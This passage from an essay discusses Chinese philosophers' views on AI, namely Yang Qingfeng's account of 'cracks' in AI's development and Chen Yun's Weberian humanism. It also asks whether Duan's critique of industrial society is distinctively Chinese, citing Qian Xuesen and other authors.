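### Yang's cracks and Chen's humanism

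Two recent Chinese authors deal directly with AI, which Duan's preface never mentions. Yang Qingfeng (杨庆峰, 2025), a philosopher at Fudan University, disputes the idea that AI develops smoothly from narrow systems through general intelligence to superintelligence. In *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* ("Reflections on the Continuity Theory of AI and an Ontological Inquiry"), Yang divides this "continuity theory" into four claims: AI remains a tool that keeps improving; its abilities rise from imitating people to matching and then surpassing them; engineers approach general intelligence as if climbing a ladder, with rungs such as the programmable computer, machine learning and deep learning; and superintelligence is the final stage of the same evolution.

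Yang compares AI's actual development to a rock that has cracked without splitting apart. The first crack is technical, as AI stops being a tool and becomes an agent. The second is philosophical, as that agent becomes a subject of knowledge. The third is ontological and concerns what kind of being AI is. Here Yang writes of an "upgrade of existence". People would face a superintelligence as a new agent and an "other".

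These cracks are compatible with steady technical progress, because a gradual change in one quantity can produce an abrupt change in another. A simple example from complexity thinking is a very large population in which pairs of people are linked at random, with an average of c links per person. While c is below 1, everyone belongs to a cluster that is tiny compared with the population. Once c passes 1, a giant cluster appears, even though each new link is like the one before. It contains a share S of the population, where S = 1 − e^(−cS). The largest cluster's share is practically zero at c = 0.9, about 18% at c = 1.1, and about 80% at c = 2.

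Kurzweil could therefore accept Yang's cracks and keep the exponential curve. Yang's argument is stronger against people who expect today's rules to cover every later system. When a drill injures someone, a court can look at the maker and the user, but it is less clear what the court should do when the injury is caused by an AI agent that chose its own steps toward a goal its user described in one sentence. Duan's premises allow for abrupt change of this kind, but applying them to AI goes beyond the preface.

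Chen Yun is more concerned with what happens to people than with what AI becomes. Chen starts from the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between value rationality, doing something because it is right in itself, and instrumental rationality, finding effective means to an end. Modernity should combine the two, but in early industry people became appendages of machines, and Chen thinks AI threatens to alienate them again. Chen opposes both accelerationism and super-alignment, and proposes that people remain the subjects of their own lives, draw on Eastern wisdom to balance the anxieties of modernity, reform education, train themselves to reflect deeply and cooperate on global governance.

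This is much more of a programme than Duan has, although a minister who agreed with all of it might still not know whether to license a particular model. Chen is also closer to super-alignment than the framing suggests. People can hardly remain the subjects of their own lives if very powerful machines escape their control, so the humanist needs some of what the alignment researcher is trying to build. The humanist can fairly add that technical control leaves open whose purposes the machine will serve.

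Duan and Chen both treat industrial civilization as part of the problem. They seem to disagree more about reason, since Chen wants to restore a balance between two kinds of reason, while Duan mocks the public kind.

### Is this a Chinese critique of the West?

Much of Duan's critique comes from the West. Complexity thinking owes a great deal to the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, and Habermas is the only thinker Duan names in the preface. This is a good objection to presenting the critique as China's answer to the West, but it doesn't apply to the preface, which contrasts industrial society with the internet. Duan doesn't respond to the objection and, on this evidence, doesn't need to.

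Duan could have cited a Chinese branch of complexity thinking. In 1990 the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen (钱学森) and two colleagues proposed a science of "open complex giant systems", such as societies and the human body. They argued that reductionist methods could not handle these systems, and wanted to combine experts' judgement with data and computer models. Qian had studied and taught in the United States, so even this branch has American roots. Its politics also differed from Kelly's, because Qian hoped it would help the state plan.

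Wang Qian (王前) and Zhang Wei (张卫) rely openly on Chinese tradition. In *从科学文化看人工智能发展的“可能”与“应当”* ("What AI Could Become and What It Should Become, Seen from Scientific Culture"), they argue that technical possibility doesn't settle what people should build. They combine modern scientific culture with four traditional principles: governing technique by the Way, putting people first, following nature, and keeping virtue and happiness together. The principle of following nature, along with their wish to protect natural human instincts, could support an objection to transhumanism that Duan's preface lacks. But it is hard to say how far that objection should extend, since vaccines also interfere with nature. Their practical proposals, such as assessing decisions in advance and reviewing them in stages, would be just as useful to someone unfamiliar with the Chinese classics.

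A critique aimed only at the West would also subject Chinese technology companies and officials to too little scrutiny. Na (2020), in *Exploring Digital Discourse with Chinese Characteristics*, examines the ideologies in China's discourse about network technology and links them to changes in the country's state-led capitalism. The industrial assumptions that Duan attacks could be present in China too.

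Nguyen and Wang (2022) warn against the opposite mistake of treating digital China as simply different from the West. They describe a Chinese digital public sphere in which people form groups and discuss current affairs across several social networks. They also consider it an oversimplification to say Chinese users don't care about privacy. Duan's remark that the old idea of privacy is outdated is therefore his own argument about the industrial age, and poor evidence of what people in China want.
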